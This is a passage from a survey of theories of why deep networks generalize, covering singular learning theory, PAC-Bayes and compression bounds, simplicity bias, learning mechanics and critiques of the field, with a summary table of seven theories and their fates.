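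Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory and a co-author of the papers by Lau, Hoogland and Urdshals, doubted this detail in a comment, and the rules above bear the doubt out. The five terms share no weights, and each contributes ½ whichever function is the true one, so every candidate has a coefficient of 5/2. The multiplicity then favours the constant. But Murfet accepted the general point that such models exist, and Lau and colleagues constructed a cleaner one in reply to Skalse. It has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

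f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ a random lookup table. λ is ½ if the true function is f₁. If it is f₂, the loss near w = 0 grows like w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. With a million examples, the penalty is 6.9 for the simple function and 0.9 for the random table, so the model favours the table.

Lau and colleagues conclude that λ measures how hard a function is for one particular model to represent, and they agree with Skalse that a preference for low λ would not by itself explain why networks find simple functions. They suspect that real networks differ from this toy example because their weights act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made answers. If so, low λ might correlate with simplicity in general. Skalse also thinks this correlation probably holds in neural networks, but sees no need for the theory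 once one assumes it. In Skalse's explanation, exponentially more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and SGD behaves roughly like a random draw from the settings that fit the data.

Murfet's reply separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all, given the classical penalty. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, provided that its large-data formulas apply in practice and that someone establishes how the Bayesian posterior relates to SGD. The second is why neural networks, among all singular models, do so well on natural data. Murfet thinks the existing results are far from answering this, because they reduce it to the question of why λ is low for networks on such data. Skalse agreed with this division and called it a better statement of the criticism than the original. Murfet accepted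 that some introductory writing had led readers to think the second question was solved, and thought the theory was mainly valuable for studying sudden changes during training.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learners, which Skalse does not consider a problem because experiments suggest that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. Many others regard the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD as the theory's main gap. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD training. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

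In November, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) took a step towards closing the gap in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. They proved that the rank of the Hessian at a minimum, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves, is at most 2λ. They also bounded the *covering number* near the best possible weights, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in that neighbourhood to a given accuracy. Covering numbers are a standard ingredient of generalization bounds that apply to any training method, including the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The new bound has 2λ as its exponent and does not explicitly contain the number of weights. It assumes that the network can represent the best possible predictor, and it holds only when the approximation is coarser than a certain threshold. It also applies only to weights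 already near the optimum and does not show that SGD reaches them.

### Are the small terms small?

A newer objection is that, even within the Bayesian setting, the formula may not work at realistic dataset sizes. Watanabe's expansion ranks its terms by their behavior as the number of training examples, n, goes to infinity. In a regular model, the terms ranked last include ½ log h for each direction of the loss landscape, where h is the curvature in that direction. With 50,000 examples, a direction contributes ½ log n = 5.4 to the leading penalty. If its curvature is 0.00001, the ½ log h term contributes −5.8 and cancels that penalty. Such a direction adds essentially no penalty until n passes roughly 1/h, and a large network may have millions of them.

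In a 2026 discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a critic argued that singular learning theory describes what happens as data grow without limit, while overparameterized networks normally have more weights than examples. The critic guessed that networks start to generalize correctly with far fewer examples than it takes for the leading terms in Watanabe's formulas to dominate. If so, the learning coefficient would not be what selects the good solutions.

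A defender of the theory replied that physicists and statisticians routinely use such expansions successfully, that many of Watanabe's own examples show the predicted effects at moderate n, and that only experiments can establish where the formula holds. The critic answered that one can also work out particular cases on paper. The defender did not claim that the theory explains why SGD generalizes, but expected Bayesian probabilities to govern SGD's behaviour to a significant degree.

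Vaintrob worked out a case in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. The network has one input, 128 hidden units with a smooth activation function (tanh) and 256 weights, and the function to learn is zero. Any output it produces by mistake is a sum of waves whose size falls off extremely fast as they get finer. With n examples, the learner can detect only waves whose squared size is above about 1/n. At ordinary dataset sizes there are few such waves, so the network has only a few effective degrees of freedom. Vaintrob's argument implies that the measured λ̂ starts low and grows roughly as the square of log n, and the results of a sampling experiment were consistent with this. λ̂ would reach the theoretical coefficient, which the post gives as 64, only at astronomically large n.

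Watanabe and a commenter pointed out that the correct coefficient is much lower than 64. Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the basic problem remains. But if λ̂ grows as the square of log n, a ceiling one quarter as high would be reached at half the log n, which reduces the number of examples needed from 10^30 to 10^15. The commenter added that in two-layer linear networks the coefficient does not grow with width, so the mismatch depends on the type of network.

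Vaintrob accepts that λ̂ correctly measures the low-loss volume around a solution at a given amount of data, which is what matters for Bayesian generalization, but considers it a mistake to attribute that volume to singularities. If so, the results on training stages and quantization would still hold, but they would be evidence about volume in general, which other theories could also explain.

It is therefore undecided whether the theory explains generalization in deep networks, though its theorems about Bayesian learners are secure. A decisive test would use small nonlinear networks whose learning coefficients mathematicians can calculate exactly. (Deep linear networks would be too easy a test, since Vaintrob expects the theory to work for some tasks on them.) Researchers would train many copies with SGD on fewer examples than there are weights, and count how often training ends in each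 kind of solution. If the counts follow n L + λ log n, and the errors on new data follow λ/n, then the coefficient explains which solutions SGD finds and how well they generalize. If the terms the formula leaves out as small determine which solutions are most common, the theory applies only to Bayesian learners with very large datasets. Answering Skalse's objection would instead require a proof that common architectures give low coefficients to the functions that occur in natural data.

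## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds: the claim that no new theory was needed

Singular learning theory ties generalization to the number of bits it takes to specify a network's weights. Older theorems convert a count of bits directly into an upper limit on test error. The simplest dates back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984, and in 1999 David McAllester proved a more general version, the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Defenders of these theorems argue that they explain deep learning. If so, theorists did not need the new theory they have been looking for since 2016.

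### A ceiling that depends on file size

Suppose a theorist writes down a code before seeing any data. The code gives every function that the network could compute its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the *countable-hypothesis bound* then holds for all these functions at once:

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

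Here C is the length of the function's string in bits and n is the number of training examples. The set of functions must be countable, and it is, because computers store weights with finite precision.

The proof gives each function a share of the permitted failure probability δ. For one function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t to e^(−2nt²). Setting this limit equal to the function's share, 2^(−C) × δ, and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. For any code of this kind, the factors 2^(−C) add up to at most 1, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one function is at most δ. Non-uniform learning, which a reader raised in reply to Chan, divides δ in a similar way among classes of functions.

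For 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the ceiling on the gap depends on the compressed size as follows:

| Compressed size | Ceiling on the gap |
|---|---|
| 180 bytes | 0.10 |
| 1 kilobyte | 0.24 |
| 18 kilobytes | 1.0 |
| 100 kilobytes | 2.4 |
| 6.6 megabytes (the small Inception network, uncompressed) | 19 |

To compute the bound for a real network, one trains it by any method, records its training error, compresses the weights into a file and uses the size of the file as C. The bound is vacuous if the file is 18 kilobytes or larger. Marking where the file ends adds about 18 units to C, which is 5,545 for a one-kilobyte file.

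Unlike the VC dimension, this bound can differ between true and random labels. A network that fits random labels can be used to recover them from the pictures, so the compressed network must contain all the information in those labels. For 50,000 labels from ten classes, that is about 21 kilobytes, which is enough to push the bound above 1. True labels depend on what is in the pictures, so a much smaller file might reproduce them.

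### Averaging over many networks

The PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single function with a distribution Q over functions, from which one draws a network at random for each prediction. The code becomes a prior P, again fixed before seeing the data. McAllester's version is

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P. Suppose P spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and Q spreads it evenly over an interval of width 0.5 in that range. The divergence is then ln 4, or two bits, the same number as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument. A sharper minimum requires a narrower Q, which increases the divergence. Rescaling a network's layers can still make its minimum sharper and so loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid.

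Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this theorem to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Then they replaced each trained weight with a bell curve and optimized the centres and widths of the curves to minimize the bound. The prior P was a bell curve around the random starting weights.

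| Network | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error with random weights drawn from Q | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

In the first row the divergence is 5,144, equivalent to about 930 bytes for 471,000 weights. With random labels it is 201,131, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. The bound grows only slightly with network size, although the best known upper bound on the VC dimension rises from 26 million to 187 million between the first two rows. The theorem covers only the randomized network, which makes about twice as many errors as the network SGD found.

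### Larger images and language models

*Compression bounds* apply the file-size idea to a network that researchers have made small. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) presents the first ones for networks of practical size, but calls them "far from tight". Its upper bound on ImageNet error was 96.5 percent, compared with an error of 99.9 percent for guessing.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They let the weights move from their random starting values only along a limited number of randomly chosen directions, so a short list of numbers describes the whole network. They also rounded those numbers to a few possible values and chose the number of directions that gave the best bound. This shrank an MNIST network to 0.38 kilobytes.

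| Data | Error from guessing | Bound from 2018 | Bound from 2022 | Bound from 2022, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column are far tighter, but Lotfi and colleagues warn against using them as an explanation. They trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound on the rest, so nearly all the learning happens before the theorem applies. The resulting bound is close to Hoeffding's inequality on held-out images, which, as Nagarajan pointed out, can be tight without explaining anything. The fair figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore 58.2 percent, while the networks of Zhang and colleagues had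 test errors as low as 11 percent.

The bounds did match several known facts. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, every bound was 100 percent. Convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones of the same size on ordinary pictures, but lost this advantage when the pixels were shuffled. The CIFAR-10 bound for ResNet-18 was 75.3 percent when every training step used all the data and 74.7 percent with SGD, which fits earlier evidence that sampling noise is not necessary for generalization.

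Language models need a modified theorem because the original requires independent examples, and the words in a document depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) counts each document as one example. It shows that a compressed version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights in its smallest size, has an error of at most 96.41 percent in predicting the next token, compared with 99.99 percent for guessing. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 writes well, but the bound on its loss is 70.76 bits per token, far above the 15.62 bits for guessing.

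In 2024 some of the same researchers found a way to count tokens instead. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a fresh draw given the tokens before it. This raised n to 1.2 trillion for their largest dataset, so they could use models that others had compressed only by rounding to two bits per weight. For LLaMA2, Meta's 2023 family of models, the upper bound on the next-token error rate was 47.5 percent with 7 billion weights and 58.3 percent with 70 billion.

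The larger model has the worse guarantee because its size raises the bound by more than its lower error rate reduces it. By a rough calculation, at two bits per weight and with 1.2 trillion tokens, 7 billion weights add about 6 points to the bound and 70 billion add about 20.

The token-level guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts already in the dataset, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of continuations, and that an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracks how well GPT-2 models of different sizes do on other tasks. These language models also have far fewer weights than training tokens, so they are not overparameterized and do not pose the same form of the puzzle that the small Inception network did.

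*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the generalization gap when the dataset grows with the model at about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a computing budget. The bound is typically about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 for random guessing. The parts of the bound that come from variation in loss between tokens and from rounding the weights both shrink as models grow. The largest part, about 1.2 nats, depends on the number of bits needed to store the model per training token. At a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, this part can fall only if larger models need fewer bits per weight, and Finzi and colleagues find that they do.

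### Soft preferences instead of hard limits

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on all four of these compression studies from 2022 on, argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Other models also fit noise harmlessly, succeed with more parameters than data, and show double descent. In his view, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not describe this behaviour because they penalize a model for everything it could represent. The countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds instead depend on which functions are likely.

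Classical advice is to avoid overfitting by restricting the functions a model can represent. A convolutional network, for example, is a fully connected network with many connections removed and the rest forced to share weights. The alternative is what Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*, where the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

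A polynomial shows how this works. Take f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J with a large J, and train it to minimize

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1

The penalty on each coefficient grows with its order. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty on x and about 328 on x¹⁵. When the data lie on a straight line, the line is the good fit with the smallest penalty, so the model chooses it even though it could produce countless other curves. When the data are more complicated, the higher-order terms reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty, so the model uses them. Wilson fitted a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty to three problems of varying complexity, using training sets of varying size. On average it did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one. A 150th-order version gave reasonable curves for structured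 data and also fitted pure noise exactly. Wilson argues that if the random-label experiment shows that networks need a new theory, then this polynomial needs one too.

The second example repeats that experiment without a network. A *Gaussian process* is a Bayesian relative of kernel regression that puts a prior directly on functions, using a kernel to set how similar the outputs for two inputs should be. Wilson fitted one to CIFAR-10 with a growing share of altered labels. Its training error stayed at zero while its test error rose steadily, as in the networks of Zhang and colleagues. The *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the prior gave to the training labels, fell as the share grew. This quantity corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so the old theory gives a weaker bound for altered labels than for clean ones.

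Wilson argues that adding parameters to a neural network strengthens its soft bias, because flat, easily compressed solutions then occupy a larger share of the weight space. Wilson grants that it is an open question why larger models should compress better, and the bounds give mixed evidence that they do. In the 2022 work on images, the bounds favoured smaller models. For GPT-2, with each document treated as one example, the bound on the loss improved slightly, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million. With each token treated as one example, and using models that others had already trained, it worsened from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 at 774 million.

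Wilson's two examples show that models other than networks can also interpolate noise and still generalize. But in both, a person specified the preference, as a penalty or a kernel. Wilson agrees that networks differ in learning their own features and in the range of problems one architecture can handle. The comparisons with the tangent kernel suggest that much of the networks' advantage comes from learning features.

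### Do networks favour simple functions?

The argument needs evidence that ordinary networks have a suitable preference. One way to look for it is to draw a network's weights at random many times and count which functions come up. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied these odds for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. This doctoral thesis incorporates the 2025 paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, written with Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis. (Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation.)

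The probability of drawing a function f was at most about 2^(−aK(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity in bits. In what Mingard calls the ordered regime, a is 1. Giving the starting weights a larger variance moves the network into a chaotic regime, where a is below 1 and the network generalizes poorly.

This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each one falls exponentially at a rate set by a. When a is 1, the two effects cancel, so each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. When a is 0.5, functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Almost every function that fits the training examples is then complicated, and its answers on new inputs are close to random. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation across trained networks, because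 Mingard changed the preference for simple functions while keeping the architecture, and generalization changed with it.

The preference depends on what counts as simple for a network. In one of Mingard's toy models, each network corresponds to a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "x₁ and x₂, or not x₃". The random draw strongly favours short lists, and weight decay strengthens this preference. The parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, can be written in one line of code. But it needs a list of 64 conditions for seven inputs, and the model generalizes badly on it.

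The results on random draws also concern networks before training. Mingard finds that, for wide networks, SGD approximates a Bayesian learner whose prior is the probability of each function in those draws. This supports the view of why networks generalize held by Skalse, who co-wrote some of the early papers. The approximation breaks down when networks learn features.

### What the guarantee leaves open

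The countable-hypothesis bound does not quite answer the complaint by Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links the simplicity of a single function to generalization. The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that assigns a one-bit string to a particular random lookup table. If that table then happened to fit all 50,000 training pictures, the bound would put its test error below 1 percent. The bound guarantees low test error for any function that fits enough training data and was assigned a short code beforehand, whether or not the function is simple. Applying this to simplicity requires the further, plausible assumption that short programs are good guesses about photographs.

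The choice of encoding also affects the bounds. Wilson notes that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But the difference matters for CIFAR-10, where a single kilobyte can add 24 percentage points to the error bound.

A larger difficulty is that the guarantee often applies to a different network from the one people use. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers many PAC-Bayes bounds once they are converted into statements about a single trained network. In their linear classifier example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier that is still right on new inputs and takes few bits to describe, provided the signal occupies few coordinates. A compression bound can give a useful guarantee for this compressed classifier, but not for the original, which stores the noise of every training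 example. Lotfi and colleagues list the link between compressed and uncompressed networks among their open questions. The difficulty matters less for the LLaMA2 models, which still write good text after rounding.

Even a tight bound would not explain how the network became compressible, because the bound can be computed only from the trained network. Dziugaite and Roy conjectured that SGD finds good solutions only when they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good, but left "the hard work of understanding the generalization properties of SGD" to others. Lotfi and colleagues show that compressible networks generalize but make no claim about the converse, so a network that is hard to compress may generalize just as well.

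The claim that no new theory was needed is therefore right about the paradox, but whether older theory explains why networks generalize is still undecided. Theorems from before 2000 are consistent with a network that can memorize random labels and still generalizes on true ones, and they distinguish the two cases. They do not predict an error of 11 percent on CIFAR-10, or identify what in SGD, the architecture or the photographs makes it possible to store an accurate network in a small file. Simon and colleagues argue that explaining how well networks perform first requires understanding phenomena that depend on the course of training and the structure of the data, and a compression bound describes neither.

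## What was replaced and what lasted

The table below compares the seven theories. The second column gives the year of an early or defining publication, and the fourth gives the result that did most to settle whether the theory explains why deep networks generalize.

| Theory | Year | Claim about networks | Decisive test | Fate | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1971 | Training can reach only a simple class of functions | Random labels, 2016 | Refuted as an explanation | Exact conditions for learning from any source of data |
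| Norm and margin bounds | 1998, 2015 | Trained networks have small weights relative to their margins | Bounds that grow with more data, and a proof against uniform convergence, 2019 | Refuted for ordinary small-batch training, restricted to some linear models | One-sided bounds for linear models that interpolate |
| Flat minima | 1997 | Flat minima generalize better, and SGD finds them | Rescaling of layers, 2017 | First claim restricted, second absorbed into the theory of the edge of stability | Sharpness-aware minimization |
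| Double descent and benign overfitting | 2019, 2020 | Past the interpolation threshold, larger models find smoother solutions | Exact results for linear regression, 2019 | Restricted to lightly regularized models, cause in deep networks undecided | A check on new theories |
| Neural tangent kernel | 2018 | Very wide networks train like linear models | Comparison with finite networks, 2019 | Restricted to lazy training, absorbed into a family of width limits | Tracing predictions to training examples |
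| Singular learning theory | 2009 | The learning coefficient, not the number of weights, measures complexity | None yet | Undecided | Estimates of the coefficient during training |
| PAC-Bayes and compression bounds | 1999 | Networks generalize because a short description can reproduce them | None yet | Undecided | Guarantees for compressed networks |

### What failed and what accumulated

Every theorem behind these theories still holds. Theorists also claimed that the theorems' assumptions or measures of complexity describe real trained networks and so explain why those networks succeed. In five of the seven cases, this claim failed or was narrowed.

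The surviving parts of these theories tend not to explain why training on natural data should end in a simple function, whether simple means a short description, a low learning coefficient or small weights. Simon and colleagues include this question among ten open directions for the field, asking whether deep networks minimize some precise notion of complexity among the functions with low loss. They do not know whether the right notion would be program length, circuit size, weight size or something else.

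Facts have accumulated more steadily than explanations, and each one limits what new theories are possible. In *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a second post from April 2026, Chan lists what any new theory must do in light of the 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter. It must depend on the data and the training method much more closely than the spectral bounds did, and it cannot rely on bounding the worst case over a whole class. It must also allow for the small irregularities that SGD leaves around training points while still capturing the large-scale regularity that explains the networks' success. Chan adds that nobody has produced one yet.

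Finding more phenomena is not always progress, though. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that researchers often invent a separate hypothesis for each surprising effect, even though there is little evidence that many of these effects occur in real applications. Besides double descent, their examples include grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that would train equally well by itself.

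Some tools have outlasted the explanations that inspired them. Engineers still use sharpness-aware minimization, although flatness doesn't account for its success. Researchers now use the tangent kernel for data attribution (estimating which training examples are responsible for a prediction), which doesn't require the kernel to explain generalization.

### How the claims fell

The experiments that did the most to discredit the VC explanation and the spectral bounds took little computation and no new equipment. Chan guesses that the table of random-label results and the 2019 plot in which the bounds rise with more data each took less computation than one request to a 2026 language model. In both cases, researchers checked a theory under a condition where it had a clear implication, which was meaningless labels in the first and a larger training set in the second.

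A few lines of algebra about rescaling layers disproved the general claim that sharp minima generalize badly. After that, experiments could test only the weaker claim that flatness correlates with good generalization.

After Yang and Hu's classification, theorists began asking which scalings let a wide network learn features, and the tangent kernel became the case in which it cannot. Theorists once used double descent to explain large networks, but now they see it as something that needs explaining.

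The two undecided theories are also the hardest to test. Nobody can calculate the exact learning coefficient of a large nonlinear network, and there is no general method for finding a network's shortest description. If a network generalizes but does not compress well, a defender of the compression account can reply that a better code might exist. The survival of these two theories is therefore weaker evidence for them than passing a test as clear as the random-label experiment would have been.

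### Learning mechanics

Wilson holds that nothing needed replacing. Most commentators agree that something did, but they disagree about how to interpret the replacements. Simon and colleagues see a young science working out its method. They call it *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. They want it to be a mathematical theory of how training changes a network's weights, judged by whether its predictions match measurements.

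Theorists would aim to predict the typical case accurately instead of proving guarantees for the worst case. Simon and colleagues think this is feasible because the architecture, data, objective and update rule are known exactly, and every weight can be recorded at every step. In their view, the difficulty is that these simple parts interact in complicated ways. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

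**Solvable models.** Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Suppose a network has to learn to multiply one of two independent data components by 4 and the other by 1. For each component it has two layers with one weight each, a and b, so it learns the product s = ab. If the two weights start equal, gradient flow changes s at the rate 2s(σ − s), where σ is the target. Growth is slow while s is small, because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. Starting from s = 0.001, the component with target 4 gets halfway there at time 1.04, when the other is still below 1 percent of its target. The other gets halfway at time 3.45. In a model with one layer, both would get halfway at the same time.

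Saxe and colleagues solved the general version in 2014. Other theorists have suggested that learning strong components first helps networks generalize, because it separates signal from noise.

**Limits.** Studying networks of infinite width gave theorists both the tangent kernel and its feature-learning alternative. Behind much of this work lies a belief that Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*. It holds that practical networks are rough, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size saves computation but generally worsens performance. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that engineers could not get in any other way.

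**Empirical laws.** Within a family of architectures, test loss falls as a power law in the number of weights and the amounts of data and computation. Engineers use these *scaling laws* to plan large training runs, but no theory can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings.

Another law comes from the rescaling that changes a minimum's flatness without changing the network's output. In the one-unit network from the discussion of flat minima, the output is w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), and w₁² − w₂² stays constant under gradient flow. It is 0 at the flat minimum, where both weights are 1, and 99.99 at the sharp one, where they are 10 and 0.1. Gradient flow that starts with equal weights therefore can't reach the sharp minimum. Theorists can derive a similar conserved quantity from each such symmetry and predict how SGD slowly changes it.

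**Training settings.** If engineers double both the learning rate and the batch size and take half as many steps, SGD follows nearly the same path. For optimizers such as Adam, theorists have argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. The μP rules cover how to adjust training settings as network width changes.

**Universality.** Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models get better, their internal representations grow more similar to those of vision models. Simon and colleagues take these similarities as a sign of a simple common cause, though they cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity.

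Most of this evidence concerns how networks train, and only some of it bears on why they generalize. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning mechanics to settle their ten open directions within a decade, a specific prediction that critics can check.

### The answer to "decades of failure"

Simon and colleagues give three reasons why a theory of deep learning may still exist, even though competent researchers have sought one for decades without finding it. Theorists have only fairly recently had large networks that work well, which they can measure to check ideas quickly. The field has also grown and drawn in physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Finally, major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop.

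The first reply fits some rows of the table better than others. Theorists proposed the VC dimension and flat minima long before large networks succeeded. But they developed the tangent kernel and the deep-network versions of the norm bounds when such networks were already available to experiment on, and these accounts still fell short. However, other researchers found within a year or two that the tangent kernel account was incomplete, as one would expect in a field that can test its ideas quickly.

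A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* defended the young-science view by arguing that physicists before the Second World War could not fully explain the sun but were not on the wrong track. Chan replied that those physicists already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced its energy. Deep learning theory has regularities like the scaling laws, comparable to the old statistical relations between a star's mass and its brightness, but only a rudimentary idea of how SGD produces capable systems.

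### Chan's review and change of mind

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan finds that Simon and colleagues make a stronger case that there will be a theory of deep learning than that it will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, work in learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew and led to more work in learning mechanics. Chan names one clear exception, the μP rules for scaling hyperparameters. Engineers told Chan that the academic theories had not helped them with large language models.

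Chan also thinks the ambition has shrunk. Learning mechanics deals in averages over many weights, so it cannot identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, or audit that network. Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour. They compare their work to physics, and they compare *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, to biology. Chan objects that such a physics would describe some important aspects of deep learning without being a theory of it, which is less than they promise in their title.

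One reader drew the opposite lesson from the weak applications, arguing that if sophisticated theories of learning cannot connect with the largest models, the missing part is probably in the data, and the field needs a theory of data. Chan was not persuaded, because theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics, and its failure did not show where to look next. Data also cannot be the whole answer, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it, so the learner's inductive bias must matter too. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.

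Three days later Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had remembered μP as the work of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, and so had not counted it as evidence that the field as a whole makes progress. After rereading the literature, Chan corrected this view. A group at Google Brain had earlier studied how signals pass through a network with random starting weights. In a very wide network, the inputs to each unit follow a bell curve, so a simple formula gives the size of the signal in each layer from its size in the previous layer.

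According to the formula, each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the average squared signal by g/2, where g is the variance of the weights times the width. With g = 2, this average stays the same through any number of layers. With g = 3 it grows about 3,300-fold over 20 layers, and with g = 1 it shrinks to about a millionth. Yang, who worked with members of that group, extended these calculations from the starting weights to the whole of training. Chan concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that held up in practice.

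Despite this change of mind, Chan still thinks a theory of why SGD generalizes, or of which features a network learns, is far from established. Chan also thinks the infinite-width work does not address the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter.

### Hoogland's case against the field

Hoogland (2023) had made a harsher argument three years earlier in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*. Hoogland, who later co-wrote the study of training stages in small Transformers, argues that classical learning theory uses the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. The criticism extends beyond generalization. Theorems that a large enough network can approximate any function don't show how efficiently it does so, and theorems about the benefits of depth rely on contrived functions that nobody needs to learn.

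Hoogland argued that theories of generalization use only two tricks. Theorists either prove uniform convergence for a class of functions, or show that a network is robust to some kind of noise and treat that as a sign that it will do well on new data. The VC dimension uses the first trick, while margins, flatness, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds use the second. Hoogland called robustness to noise an imperfect proxy that its proponents oversell, and argued that theorists end up competing over bounds that yield little insight. Hoogland wanted more work on observed phenomena such as double descent, and thought singular learning theory was the most likely to lead to a real theory because it examines the structure inside a class of models.

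The grouping describes the record well, and the failures of flatness and the spectral bounds support the doubt about robustness as a proxy. The criticism of vacuous bounds is weaker now that researchers have non-vacuous ones for large language models. The objection to wrong limits also applies to Hoogland's own candidate, whose central formulas hold in the limit of infinitely many examples.

Commenters on Hoogland's post asked for a stricter test. One was still waiting for any theory to predict something nobody had yet observed, saying that theorists had mostly rationalized known properties. Another said that singular learning theory had not yet predicted non-trivial properties of real networks, and had done less of this than the tangent kernel, which Hoogland dismissed. Hoogland agreed that the post had not given enough evidence and promised more in its sequels. By this test, μP is still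 the best success in the record, because engineers could use it to predict which settings would suit a large model.

### New unifying accounts in 2026

Theorists have meanwhile kept proposing general explanations. In February, *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) treated all learning as estimating the probability of each output given the input. It derived limits on the generalization gap from the information a network discards, the largest loss it can incur and the remaining uncertainty between features and labels. In October, *Neural Expansion* traced generalization to the growth, during training, of regions around the training examples where the network's answer stays the same, so that new inputs fall inside them.

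Both proposals accept the earlier failures. Qi cites the known objections to VC bounds, flatness and the tangent kernel as reasons for a new framework. *Neural Expansion* more modestly presents its geometry as a complement to existing theories. In one of its experiments, with a network trained on MNIST, region size and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 over ten passes through the data. This is weak evidence that region size affects accuracy, because almost anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. The researchers also changed the regions directly, which is a better kind of test.

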